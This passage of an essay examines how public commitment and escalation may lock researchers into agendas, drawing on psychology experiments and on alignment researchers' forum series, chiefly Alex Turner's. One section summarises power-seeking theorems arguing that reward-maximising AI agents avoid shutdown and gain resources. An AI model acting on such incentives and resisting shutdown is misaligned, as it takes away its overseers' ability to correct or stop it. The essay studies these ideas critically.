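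The problem is less serious for a series of posts. An author may also do many unrelated things between two posts, but the second post links to the first, uses its terms and often begins by summarising it, so continuing the series keeps reminding the author of the first step.

Falk and Zimmermann's donation experiment shows that a first step can also hold people back. Students who had earlier named a hypothetical sum gave 29% less than those who had not. (The paper puts the difference at 42%, but that is how much more the others gave.) Falk and Zimmermann had expected naming a sum to raise donations, because students would name a generous one when it cost them nothing and then feel obliged to pay it. Instead, students named low sums, which seem to have held them back even though quiz questions came in between and nobody reminded them of their answers.

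Most of these students gave exactly what they had named, but this is only weak evidence that they felt pressure to match it, because a student who wanted to give €5 would have named €5 and given it anyway. The difference between the two groups is better evidence, and it suggests that a modest first statement may keep later ones modest. An author who begins with a cautious claim might therefore find it easier to stay cautious. With 32 students in each group, the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the size of this effect.

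### Investing more in a failing choice

In all these experiments, people took a second step without learning that the first had been a mistake. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw studied what happens when they do learn this. He had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between two branches of a company. Some chose which branch would receive the first $10 million. For others, a previous executive had made that choice. Staw told the students that the chosen branch had done either well or badly, and asked how much of a further $20 million they would give it.

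| Average further funding for the chosen branch | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Somebody else had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Students who were responsible for a failing choice gave it the most money. Staw explained this as self-justification, because a recovery would show that their first decision had been sound.

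Prior preference could explain part of the difference. Students who chose a branch presumably thought it was the better one, while those who took over somebody else's choice may have preferred the other branch from the start. The first group would then give their branch more money whether or not they wanted to justify themselves. But this should also have happened when the branch did well, and the difference then was only $0.8 million, compared with $3.7 million when it did badly. Self-justification, or something like it, better explains the rest.

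We still can't say that these students made a mistake, because giving a struggling branch more money can be sensible and the case had no correct answer. Staw also measured spending, not belief. A student might have expected the branch to fail again and funded it anyway, hoping for a lucky recovery.

Other researchers have not always found the effect. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, tested decisions about advertising and product design in seven comparisons with 365 participants, and found little sign that people favoured projects that were doing poorly. A meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, found that personal responsibility does increase escalation on average, but is one of many influences, along with features of the project and the organisation. A meta-analysis of published studies can overestimate an effect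 if journals prefer positive results, and much of this research, like Staw's, has students playing executives.

Staw and two colleagues later studied real decisions by Californian banks. Banks acknowledged more of their bad loans after senior managers had left, as we would expect if managers were reluctant to write off loans made during their tenure. Mounting losses may also have driven managers out, so the study doesn't show which came first. But the finding is consistent with the experiment, and it suggests that people find it easier to call a decision a failure when someone else made it.

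The replication of induced compliance in 39 laboratories makes Staw's explanation less certain, because the students who felt freer to refuse did not change their attitudes more. It doesn't contradict his result, though, since those students had no bad outcome to justify, while Staw's had just learned that their choice had lost money.

### A series of six posts

To see how small steps could add up in research, suppose an author invents the term "quiet drift" for a gradual change in an AI system's aims that its test results don't reveal. The author publishes six posts about it over a year. Each adds a claim that is 85% likely to be right if all the earlier claims are right.

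| Post | What it adds to the argument | Chance that every claim so far is right | What giving up the first post would now cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defines the term | Quiet drift is one real phenomenon | 85% | A correction |
| 2. Claims that it matters | It is a serious source of risk | 72% | A public judgement about priorities |
| 3. Builds on it | A proposed method can measure it | 61% | Months of work that use the definition |
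| 4. Answers critics | The main objections fail | 52% | The replies, and perhaps some pride |
| 5. Recruits collaborators | They can make progress on it now | 44% | Other people's time |
| 6. Announces a programme | The plan will produce useful results in two years | 38% | Funding and deadlines |

The third column is 0.85 raised to the number of posts, which gives 0.377 after six. No single post looked doubtful, and a careful reader who accepts the first five and examines only the sixth should think the sixth is probably right. But its 85% chance of being right assumes the first five hold, and the chance that all six hold is less than half as high.

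This result doesn't depend on psychology. The same six claims in one long paper would also have a 38% chance of all being right. But a series spreads the claims over a year instead of presenting them together, and readers probably comment mostly on the latest post. An author who asks only whether each new post follows from the previous ones can reach the sixth without ever estimating the chance that all six claims are right.

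The total is sensitive to the individual estimates. At 95% per step it would be 74%, and at 70% it would be 12%. Multiplying can also make an argument look weaker than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has described a multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split a claim into many steps, give each a middling probability and multiply these to get a tiny number. They forget that if the early steps are right, the later ones often become much more likely. There may also be more than one way to succeed. If the measurement method in the third post fails but there is an even chance of finding another, the third step rises from 85% to 92.5% and the total from 38% to 41%.

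Suppose a serious objection to the definition arrives after the sixth post and, as in the opening example, is four times more likely to arise if the definition is faulty than if it is sound. The author's confidence in the first step should fall from 85% to 59%, which lowers confidence in the whole argument from 38% to 26%. Someone as stubborn as the author in that example would treat the objection as only 1.6 times more likely, and would lower confidence only to 78% for the first step and 35% for the whole argument. Someone who no longer considers the first post open to question wouldn't change either figure.

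Each post might also make this objection harder to accept in a different way. The first takes little effort and is voluntary and usually unpaid, so it resembles the first requests that worked best in the foot-in-the-door experiments. The second is the same kind of act on the same subject, like the two road signs. The third adds work that the author would have to redo. The fourth could show the author that the definition is faulty, but by then the author has three posts to defend, and Tetlock and colleagues found that people in that position think in simpler terms.

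The fifth post brings in people who may have turned down other work. Some of the author's obligations to them are reasons to continue, at least long enough to finish a joint paper, but they don't make the definition more likely to be right. After the sixth post, the author, much like Staw's students, controls a budget for something they chose. When the first disappointing result comes, the author will have to decide whether to spend more or stop.

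An author who stays with quiet drift at that point may or may not be locked in, meaning that they continue with an agenda because of what they said or invested earlier, even though present evidence favours changing it. A 26% chance of success can still be worth pursuing. To tell whether the author is locked in, we would have to know whether they would choose the programme today if they had not yet published or spent anything on it.

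### How far the analogy holds

In the foot-in-the-door experiments, a stranger asked residents to put up the large sign, and they only had to say yes or no. Authors mostly choose their own next step, although readers who ask for another instalment are making something close to a request. The residents who agreed also weren't making a mistake, since they had no evidence that road signs were useless. Nobody asked whether their opinion of safe driving had changed. The experiments therefore support the idea that a small act makes people somewhat more willing to do a related, larger one, but not that it makes them more confident that the larger one is wise.

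Other parts of the analogy are stronger. Staw's students had made a choice themselves, received bad news about it and then decided how much more to invest, which is close to what an author does when a research agenda runs into trouble. The donation experiment is also relevant because the students kept to figures they had named themselves. Neither experiment measured confidence in a claim, so for that we have to rely on the pea experiment, which involved only one statement and one piece of news.

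The idea that belief in a claim grows with each post is still a conjecture. Most of these experiments had only two steps, and we can't assume that six would have three times the effect. People may react mainly to the first step, or grow tired of the subject. Completed series are also a misleading sample, because authors who found a fatal flaw partway through stopped writing. Those who finished may be unusually committed, or may have had better ideas.

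It also matters whether the author planned the series. Freedman and Fraser's participants didn't know a second request was coming, so the first could lead them to agree to something they had not intended to. An author who outlined all six posts before publishing any had already chosen the programme, so escalating commitment is the more relevant risk for them. The foot-in-the-door effect is more likely to matter to an author who only meant to define a term, got an encouraging response, and a year later was hiring people for a research programme.

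## Alignment agendas published in series on research forums

The experiments studied people's positions on pea counts, policies and debating motions, but none followed a researcher through several years of defending an agenda. The best evidence about researchers in that position comes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where authors publish early, leave their posts up, and sometimes return years later to explain what they got wrong.

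### How the forums might affect commitment

Most features of the two sites could either strengthen or weaken an author's commitment. The entries below are inferences from the experiments, and nobody appears to have tested them on a forum. On LessWrong, a sequence is a series of posts that readers can browse as a single work. In the yearly review, users assess and vote again on posts from the previous calendar year.

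| Feature | How it could strengthen commitment | How it could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Real names and lasting usernames | Readers can trace every claim to its author | Readers also see who has admitted mistakes before |
| Permanent, dated posts | Critics can quote an old claim against a new one | Authors can put a dated correction at the top |
| Votes | Approval may come before anyone has tested the claim | Readers can vote for a retraction too |
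| Sequences | Later posts depend on earlier ones | A closing post gives the author a reason to take stock |
| Public comments | Authors answer objections in front of others | Objections arrive while the next post is still a draft |
| Yearly review | Success makes a post part of the site's canon | Authors have a normal occasion to say a post has aged badly |
| Funders and employers among the readers | A change of direction may cost money or a job | Some funders may prefer candour to persistence |

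At least one author has felt some of these pressures. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner, who posted as TurnTrout during his PhD, wrote that he had worried about upvotes and about winning arguments, and had dreaded a comment that would tear a post apart. His funders could also read what he wrote. He thanked three organisations for supporting his main series, and one of them, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, later took him on as a postdoctoral researcher. But readers seem to have liked the confession. LessWrong included the post in its podcast of selected posts, and several commenters thanked him for writing it.

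### "Cached Selves"

LessWrong's users have known about commitment effects almost since the site began. In *Cached Selves* (2009), Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argued that people who say something without obvious outside pressure tend to go on believing it, because they build their picture of themselves partly from what they remember saying. Salamon and Rayhawk thought this applied to their own community, where someone who chooses words to win over donors or collaborators may end up believing what those people want to hear.

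Salamon and Rayhawk cited the one-dollar experiment as part of their evidence. They also described an experiment in which Jonathan Freedman told boys aged seven to nine not to play with an attractive robot, threatening some severely and others mildly. Later, a different adult left the boys alone with the robot and said they could play with it. Most of the severely threatened boys played with it, while most of the mildly threatened boys did not, apparently because they had concluded that they didn't want to. This result concerns behaviour, as does the road-sign experiment, which Salamon and Rayhawk call their most unsettling example. They say that nearly everyone agreed to the first request about the signs, although Freedman and Fraser did not report that figure.

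In 2021, one of the two added a note at the top, writing that most of the priming studies had probably failed to replicate and that readers shouldn't treat the cited studies as a reason to find the essay's suggestions useful. The author still used many of the suggestions and felt that they helped. Priming is the influence of a brief, unnoticed cue on later behaviour, and the essay mentions it mainly to introduce commitment, so the note gives little reason to doubt the commitment studies in particular. The replication in 39 laboratories three years later gave a stronger reason. According to the essay, people are most likely to keep believing a statement they seem to have made by choice, but the replication found no effect of reminding people that they had a choice.

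Salamon and Rayhawk offered their suggestions, which include anonymity and warning people that you often change your mind, only as ideas to consider. They also guessed that the site's readers might be less susceptible than average to some of these effects, and pointed out that the community could test this.

### Impact measures

Turner's main series was about side effects. An AI system that has to clean a room quickly might break a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. An impact measure penalises large effects of any kind, so designers would not have to list everything they care about. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) proposed one called attainable utility preservation, which penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve a range of other, randomly generated goals. Pushing a crate into a corner where it stays stuck puts some of those goals out of reach, so the system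 has a reason to go around the crate. Turner described the idea as a closed-form solution to low impact, meaning that an explicit formula would solve the problem.

Alex Turner wrote *Reframing Impact* as a series of 15 posts, which took about 700 hours over nine months. In the opening post, he claimed that an impact measure would be the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful system with a flawed objective from ruining things, without assuming anything about the objective.

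In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Turner also asked readers for the strongest case against the approach. One commenter argued that a measure with no information about human values may be unable to separate the effects that matter from those that don't, so it might be impossible for a measure to be both useful and neutral about values. The commenter added that neutrality wasn't essential, as long as designing a measure was easier than teaching an AI system what people value.

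His public confidence fell while the series was still running. In the second-to-last post, he wrote that he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. In the last, he gave a 25% probability that a simple closed-form way of avoiding catastrophe exists. He gave a 65% probability that, in systems less capable than people, some version of his method solves side effects for a very wide class of real tasks. Avoiding catastrophe is a different goal from low impact, so the 25% doesn't measure exactly how far he had moved since 2018. But he was clearly more cautious, which we wouldn't expect if every post just tied him more firmly to the agenda.

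Turner nevertheless kept working on impact measures and related theorems for about two more years. In his 2022 retrospective, he called the method "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with general abilities at or above human level) and said he should have stopped much earlier. He blamed his concern for looking defensible and his preference for problems with clear boundaries, where proving another theorem felt good. In the summer of 2019, a colleague had suggested he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem. He told himself he should read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation.

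He describes something close to self-justification in his account of what finally changed his mind. In early 2022, a new idea made him more optimistic about alignment in general, and he suddenly felt worse about several older approaches, including his own, even though the new idea didn't seem to give him any specific objection to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to the hope that they could work, and that he could admit his doubts only once he had something else to hope for. If so, his earlier confidence had been too high for reasons unrelated to the evidence. But the new idea may instead have helped him better understand what a solution requires, so that he was right to lower his estimates even though he couldn't say why.

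By October 2024 Turner was giving a different reason. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and systems trained in simulated games, but it came from language models, which would probably understand that someone who wants a clean room also wants the vases intact. He now thought the method might one day be useful in AI agents. The signalling model predicts that authors will blame changed circumstances to protect their reputations, but Turner had published the less flattering explanation two years earlier.

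### Theorems about power

The seventh post in the series, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, appeared in December 2019 with the first version of a paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard simplified model of an agent that chooses one action after another. The paper was an attempt to prove what AI safety researchers had long argued informally, that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and gain resources.

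In the post's main example, an agent can take some candy immediately or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each of these three outcomes is final and has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent cares mostly about the long run, it should aim for whichever outcome has the highest reward. Two of the three are available only by waiting, so waiting is best for two thirds of possible reward functions. Waiting also preserves what the post calls power, which is the average, over all these reward functions, of the best reward the agent can still obtain. With n outcomes left to choose from, that average is

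n / (n + 1)

It is therefore one half after taking the candy and two thirds after waiting. The same argument applies to shutdown. If shutdown is one of 100 final outcomes, it has the highest reward in only 1% of cases, and an agent that maximises reward will avoid it in the other 99%. Turner concluded that avoiding shutdown serves most goals in any such model of a real-world task that includes a shutdown state.

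Critics doubted that this was very relevant to real AI systems, which don't behave optimally. One commented that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft but could still be sure that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner compared the objection to replying "real cows aren't spheres" when somebody explains how a spherical cow rolls downhill. Thorstad later argued in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind do not support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival.

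Turner changed his mind for a related reason. In July 2022, two years and seven months after the first version, he argued in the post *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward adjusts a system's inner workings during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal. If so, a theorem about the best way to collect reward may be of little use for predicting what a trained system will do. In May 2023 he added a note to the original post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". By October 2024 he was proud of the mathematics but sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper because it might mislead people.

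Turner kept part of the argument. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They found that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. In the 2023 note, Turner recommends this paper as the more realistic treatment.

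Turner had recognised part of the problem long before. At the end of the series, he published a probability of 75% for the claim that powerful training methods using arbitrary rewards generally produce agents that try to take over the world. In a footnote, he conceded that the theorems covered only optimal behaviour in environments the agent can fully observe, which isn't realistic, but said they were still informative. So he changed his mind partly by giving more weight to a limitation he already knew about. The author in our opening example similarly hears a strong objection and treats it as a weak one.

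Other well-informed people still disagree with his later view. When Turner wrote that he should have stopped this work sooner, a commenter on the retrospective replied that it could help researchers build systems without such incentives. The commenter also considered a formal paper a much better reference for machine learning researchers than *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the same idea. Readers also liked the original post, which has a score of 160 on the contents page of TurnTrout's *Reframing Impact* (2019). The other eight of the first nine posts score between 45 and 97. Some of those votes may have come after the correction, but the scores suggest that early approval is a poor guide to whether an author will stand by a post.

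### Shard theory and steering vectors

Turner became more optimistic in 2022 because of shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. Most arguments about dangerous AI assume that a system will pursue a single goal. According to shard theory, people and trained AI systems have many drives, or shards, which different situations activate. For example, someone might care more about a friend who is in the room because they learned to care mostly in the friend's presence. If AI systems work this way, one with some good drives may be safe enough without a perfect overall goal.

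Turner published this idea sooner than he would have published his earlier ones. In his retrospective, he gives it about a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment. He thought this was enough to justify publicising the theory quickly, although he expected to end up looking slightly silly. He and his collaborators published a dozen posts in 2022.

The main criticism of shard theory, from *ricraz's shortform*, is that it largely restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are collections of rules of thumb. ricraz would have preferred a version in which simple drives combine into larger ones that pursue goals more deliberately. In October 2024, about two years after the series, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had called it a frame and stated its claims one by one so critics could have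 tested them more easily. He conceded some of the criticism of how he presented the theory but little of the criticism of its content.

He had stopped writing about it at the end of 2022, though he still believed in it. He gave three reasons: AI was moving fast and he wanted to make a concrete difference, he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and another researcher had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. An outsider could easily have taken his silence for a change of mind.

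Turner's experimental work led him to make a prediction that was easier to test. In January 2023 he found that he could steer a small maze-solving network away from its target by subtracting a pattern of numbers from its internal activity. After the method worked in a few mazes, he wrote down a 60% probability that such steering vectors would be a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers followed. At Google DeepMind, he and a colleague used steering vectors on an early version of Gemini 1.5 and raised its scores on a test of truthfulness by more than 10%. With the next version, careful prompting did at least as well, and they ended the project.

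In January 2025, Turner recalled feeling himself resist the result as it came in. He asked himself what hurt most and realized it was losing a bet. He then made himself say that he had been wrong to be excited about this direction and that the researcher he had bet against was more right. After that, he found the rest easier. He also treated the result as slight evidence against shard theory, since he had expected steering to strengthen a truthful mode that the model already had. He changed his view two years after his first estimate, but the contrary result left far less room for interpretation than the objections to his earlier work.

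Turner has since moved his writing to his own website, where he keeps a public list of mistakes. His published research up to September 2025 was on another subject, training models to give the same answer when irrelevant parts of a prompt change.

### A plan that stays the same

John Wentworth's agenda has changed much less. He has posted a plan for AI alignment near the end of each year since 2021. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with understanding agency and abstraction well enough to interpret AI systems reliably. Researchers would then look among a system's internal concepts for a suitable goal and redirect its planning towards that goal. In his 2025 update, Wentworth describes the first step in the same words and writes that the plan hasn't changed too much over the past few years.

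It rests on the hypothesis that some concepts are natural, meaning that any capable mind would find them useful. In a box of gas, collisions quickly destroy information about individual molecules, so even a superintelligent observer can predict the gas's later behaviour only from a few quantities such as its energy, volume and number of molecules. If important human concepts are natural in this way, an AI system should have them too, and researchers could learn to find them.

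In 2023 and 2024, Wentworth concentrated on natural latents, a mathematical account of information that many separate parts of a system share. In 2025 he shifted his main focus to finding the next advance. He attributed the shift to progress, describing natural latents as a foothold for further work. He also listed what they had not explained, including how to represent the shared information and how to derive general laws from it.

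A commenter on the 2025 update was less impressed. They thought concepts such as love and humour might depend on how human minds work, so an AI system with a different kind of mind might not have them. They also thought Wentworth was trying to build a general theory from too few examples and had made less progress than he had led readers to expect.

Wentworth has reviewed his agenda every year, but after four years its central bet is the same. He may be revising too little, or he may have had little reason to revise. Foundational research can be slow, and he expects an understanding of abstraction to help with many possible plans, so the failure of one plan wouldn't count heavily against the work. His outlines don't give a probability for the central claim, so readers can't tell whether he has become somewhat more or less confident in it since 2023. If he keeps to his usual schedule, the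 next update will appear at the end of 2026.

### Forecasters who revise on a schedule

Some AI forecasters also publish regular updates, but theirs give numbers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI system that can take over an AI company's programming work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median is the date by which he thinks its arrival is as likely as not. Kokotajlo and colleagues also published Plan A, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, he has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

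Forecasters who publish quarterly updates can move a date by more than a year without embarrassment, because readers expect new evidence and a forecaster who never moved would look inattentive. They can also change a date without withdrawing an argument, whereas an author who gives up the central claim of a sequence has to explain what happens to every post that relied on it.

Forecasters can still be attached to their views. They may readily change a date while keeping the assumptions behind it, such as the belief that automated coding would soon lead to much more powerful AI. They may also move the date too little each time. Nordhaus's test could detect this by checking whether successive revisions tend to go in the same direction, but it needs a long run of forecasts. One revision shows only that these forecasters are willing to change a public number.

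### What the cases can't show

The table gives the time between each first public claim, or recorded estimate, and the author's clearest later change.

| Agenda | First claim | Clearest change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | 2018 | Rejected for AGI alignment, 2022 | About 4 years |
| Power-seeking theorems | December 2019 | Argued that reward isn't the goal, July 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
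| Shard theory | 2022 | Presentation only, October 2024 | About 2 years |
| Steering vectors | January 2023 | Accepted a negative result, January 2025 | 2 years |
| The Plan | 2021 | Central bet unchanged in 2025 | None so far |

We can't tell from the third and fourth rows whether Turner got faster at changing his mind, because the times depend on when good evidence arrived, which nobody recorded. If the decisive objection to impact measures appeared in 2019, he took three years to respond, which is slow. If it appeared in early 2022, when language models had begun to change what researchers expected, he responded within months. Holding on to an agenda may also have been right given the evidence available at the time, even if the agenda later failed.

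Four of the five rows come from Turner because he is unusually willing to publish his mistakes. Authors who lost confidence and quietly moved on, or who changed their minds before finishing a first post, left much less to study. *What just happened?*, a forum post that asks alignment researchers to acknowledge the field's mistakes, implies that published accounts of them are too rare. We can't tell from Turner's record how often other authors stick with a failing agenda, or how long they take to leave it.

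His explanations are also hard to check. When he wrote in 2022 that vanity and comfort had kept him on his old agendas, he was already promoting a new one, so he had some reason to judge the old ones harshly. Under Bem's self-perception theory, he may have inferred his motives from his behavior, as a reader would, and he said he only suspected some of them. Posting on a forum also wasn't the only possible cause. He was writing a dissertation with 281 theorems, had funding for the work and was submitting papers to conferences. A PhD student who had never posted on a forum might have stayed with the same subject for just as long.

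### What a proper study would measure

In a better study, researchers would recruit authors with finished but unpublished drafts and privately ask each how likely the draft's central claim is to be right. They would then randomly assign each author either to publish immediately under their own name or to wait three months. During that time, paid critics who didn't know which drafts were public would send every author their strongest objection, and the authors would privately give a new probability. Comments and votes on the published posts would need to stay off until then, because otherwise their authors would also be responding to praise and criticism that the others hadn't received.

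A panel of experts who also didn't know which drafts were public could estimate how much each objection should change the draft author's confidence. The panel's mistakes should affect both groups about equally. Suppose authors in both groups began with 70% confidence in their claims, and the panel estimated that it should have fallen to 37%. If it fell to 43% among authors still waiting to publish and only to 52% among those who had published, publication would account for nine points of the published group's 15-point shortfall.

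The researchers should also ask published authors what they would say in public, and record how many hours each later spends on the agenda. This would distinguish authors who still believe the claim and work on it from those who have privately given it up but keep defending it, and from those who still believe it but have moved on, like Turner with shard theory. The researchers would have to follow authors who drop out as carefully as those who stay.

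Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 64 authors in each group. Alignment research may not have 128 authors with a suitable draft at the same time, so the study would probably have to run for several years or include authors from other fields. An easier alternative would be to list every new sequence on the forums in a given year and ask its author for a private probability every three months. This would also follow authors who stop writing without announcing it, but it couldn't isolate the effect of publication.

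## Early criticism against early lock-in

Nobody has randomly assigned authors to publish early or wait, so researchers have to rely on weaker evidence when deciding when to post an unfinished idea. Posting early lets critics see the idea while it is still easy to change, but the public commitment may make the author less willing to change it. Experienced writers disagree about which effect matters more, partly because some are talking about writing early and others about publishing early.

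### Writing early and publishing early

Holden Karnofsky's *Learning By Writing* (2022) recommends forming a view long before one is qualified to have it. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reads a few prominent pieces on each side of a question, writes down a bold hypothesis and defends it aggressively. The defence usually fails almost at once, and he uses the failure to decide what to read next. In his main example, he first claimed that life had improved steadily throughout history. He then argued the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right which farming destroyed, and he now thinks both claims are wrong.

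Writing exposes gaps in understanding that reading leaves hidden. Karnofsky often finishes reading convinced that he knows what he thinks, then discovers when he starts writing that he doesn't. He doesn't need an audience to find these gaps. He shows a draft to friends only when he can no longer easily find faults in it himself, and to experts and the public after that. According to *First Post* (2021), which introduced his blog, he writes most of its posts at least a month before they appear. He reversed his view of human history before any reader could hold him to the first version. His example therefore supports writing early and publishing fairly late.

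Other benefits do require readers. In *Some thoughts on public discourse* (2017), Karnofsky writes that other people's reactions show him which parts of his thinking are most controversial, and that publishing attracts people who may later become well-informed critics. Publishing can also bring researchers together. *My supervillain origin story* describes readers who were halfway through an email telling a paper's authors it was wrong when they noticed the paper already dealt with their counterexample. One of them came to admire the paper, and discussing related ideas with another admirer improved both people's research.

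A dated public estimate may also keep its author from drifting towards the forum's usual opinion, much as written answers helped Deutsch and Gerard's students resist the group, though a private note would probably have some of the same effect. A reply in *Where is the best place to post butterfly ideas* adds a reason that concerns the community more than the author. It argues that people are too eager to punish anything that looks like hubris, and that posting early ideas openly would make the practice normal. If so, each author who posts early makes it a little easier for the next to do the same.

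### Reasons to wait

The phrase "butterfly idea" comes from *Butterfly ideas*, a LessWrong post about thoughts that are too fragile for hard criticism. If a critic refutes a clumsy first statement of such an idea, everyone may conclude that the idea itself has failed. The author almost never discusses these ideas in public, because people there often read with half their attention and respond to a simplified version. She therefore publishes the most defensible part of what she thinks.

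People often complain that comments reward confident claims, but comments may also reward safe ones. An author who wants approval can exaggerate a claim or replace it with one that nobody would dispute. Either way, critics never see the uncertain view that most needs testing.

Sheltering an idea from criticism also has drawbacks. The same author recalls arguing against a friend's proposal, which would have required a lot from her, until the friend asked her to stop. They talked about the friend's goals instead. A week later, the evidence had confirmed all her objections and they dropped the proposal. She still valued the conversation because it taught her about her friend, but she would not have spent that much effort on somebody less close, and strangers on a forum have even less reason to do so.

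A commenter on the post doubted that groups are always too inattentive for this kind of work, and quoted Richard Feynman's memories of a Manhattan Project committee. The physicists disagreed, each made his point once, and the chairman picked the best argument. Feynman was surprised that Arthur Compton, who was right, never repeated himself. Few comment threads work like this, but the story suggests that inattention and status do more damage than the mere presence of other people.

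Karnofsky worries about readers who fix on the first version. By 2017 he had raised his estimate of the reputational risk of public writing, because some people look for sentences to quote in bad faith and many others never correct the impression those quotes leave. An author who revises a post within a day may still have to answer for the original a year later. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who have already taken a position tend to bolster it when they expect to justify it, so having to defend an early post may crowd out further exploration.

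Some of the pressure to keep a position exists before a researcher has published anything. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, tsvibt tells alignment researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it could bring collaborators, recognition or funding, and then to look for the reason it cannot work. tsvibt also warns that people go years without questioning an assumption, until they have settled into a research life built on it.

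tsvibt adds that none of this is a reason to crush butterfly ideas, and awestover, in *Alignment meta research algorithm*, suggests doing the two jobs in turn. One person helps another to develop an idea, asks whether it is ready for criticism, and only then offers counterexamples, which the next round tries to repair. This is easier in conversation than on a forum, where each reader decides separately when to start objecting. The EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* offers authors a label saying that criticism of the argument won't be as useful yet. Authors who use it may find collaborators, but they put a claim on record while discouraging the early criticism that was the main reason to post it.

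### A simple model

Suppose a draft contains a serious flaw. To correct it, critics have to find the flaw and the author has to act on what they say. If the aim is to catch the flaw, publishing early is better when

(chance that critics find it) × (chance that the author acts on it)

is higher in public than in private. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | Critics find the flaw | Author acts on it | Flaw corrected |
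|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Show a draft privately | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Publishing is the better choice here, but the two options are equal if the public author's willingness to act falls to 0.4 (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), and below that publishing is worse. In general, if publishing doubles the chance that critics find the flaw, it is the better choice unless it more than halves the author's willingness to act.

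On the same numbers, showing the draft privately before publishing it corrects more flaws than publishing immediately, but it delays publication. The private stage corrects 24% of flaws. If public critics then find 60% of the flaws that private readers missed, the total corrected rises to 45%. If public critics would have found every flaw that private readers can find, the second stage adds less and the total is 39%. Both totals assume that private discussion doesn't harden the author's view.

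The model leaves out several things, including delay. Critics save far more work by finding a flaw before the second post than after the sixth. Readers also benefit from unfinished work. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2017 post said that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them months of duplicated effort. But other researchers may build on a mistake, and the damage grows until somebody corrects it. The model also treats acting on criticism as always good, but criticism can be wrong, as when the readers in *My supervillain origin story* nearly sent a mistaken refutation of a correct paper. An author who gave way to every objection would score perfectly on the model's second term while abandoning many true claims.

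The two willingness figures also change over time. If public willingness fell from 0.5 at the first post to 0.35 by the fourth, publishing would correct 21% of flaws, less than the private route's 24%. But an author who drafts privately has also put a year of work into the claims, and writing a claim down seems to commit its author somewhat even when nobody reads it, so private willingness can fall too. If it fell to 0.6 over the same year, the private route would correct only 18%.

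### How often critics find serious flaws

There appear to be no figures on how often comments on alignment forums find substantive errors. The closest figures are comment rates on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two servers for biology and medicine preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* cites one study in which about 16% of preprints from the first ten months of the pandemic received a comment on the server, and another in which only 7% of preprints posted in 2020 received one within seven and a half months.

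Many comments on preprints contain no criticism. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* covers 1,983 preprints with exactly one comment. Non-authors wrote 1,366 of these comments, of which 42% included praise, 17% included criticism and 10% reported an issue (the categories overlap). *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* counted criticisms, corrections and suggestions together and found at least one in 694 of 1,317 comments from non-authors.

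Those 694 comments can have reached at most 694 of the 1,026 preprints in the sample, or 68%. If 16% of all preprints attract any comment, at most roughly 11% attract a public criticism, correction or suggestion. The model's first term could be higher because it concerns only drafts with a serious flaw. But it could be 0.6 here only if fewer than one preprint in five had such a flaw and nearly every critical comment found one.

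When criticism comes, it comes fairly quickly. Among preprints with a single comment, critical comments appeared after a median of 21 days, and comments that detected an issue appeared after a median of 18. That is soon enough to help somebody who posts every two months. But Inkhaven, a blogging bootcamp, expels anybody who fails to publish a post a day, according to *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, so its participants would have written some 20 more posts before a typical criticism arrived.

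Publishing also brings authors more feedback than public comments show. In the COVID-19 survey, more than half of authors reported receiving feedback, and only 41.6% of it was open, so most of it must have been private. An author can concede a point in an email without an audience, even though the original claim is still public. The model therefore separates public from private criticism too sharply.

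Karnofsky's experience fits this. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he could hardly think of a case where a comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed his organisation's views. Most of the valuable criticism came from a few well-informed people, usually people the organisation had some relationship with. This doesn't show which term of the model was low. Outsiders may have found little, or they may have found real problems that Open Philanthropy failed to recognise. Karnofsky accepts that some of the unpersuasive critics may have been right.

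He also accepts part of a less flattering explanation, that he valued public discussion more when he was an outsider who needed information than when he was an insider who could usually get it. This matters for anyone thinking of copying him, because a newcomer with no expert friends might have a 0.1 chance of finding the flaw privately instead of 0.3. The private route would then correct only 8% of flaws, and publishing would correct more unless the author's willingness to revise in public fell below about 0.13.

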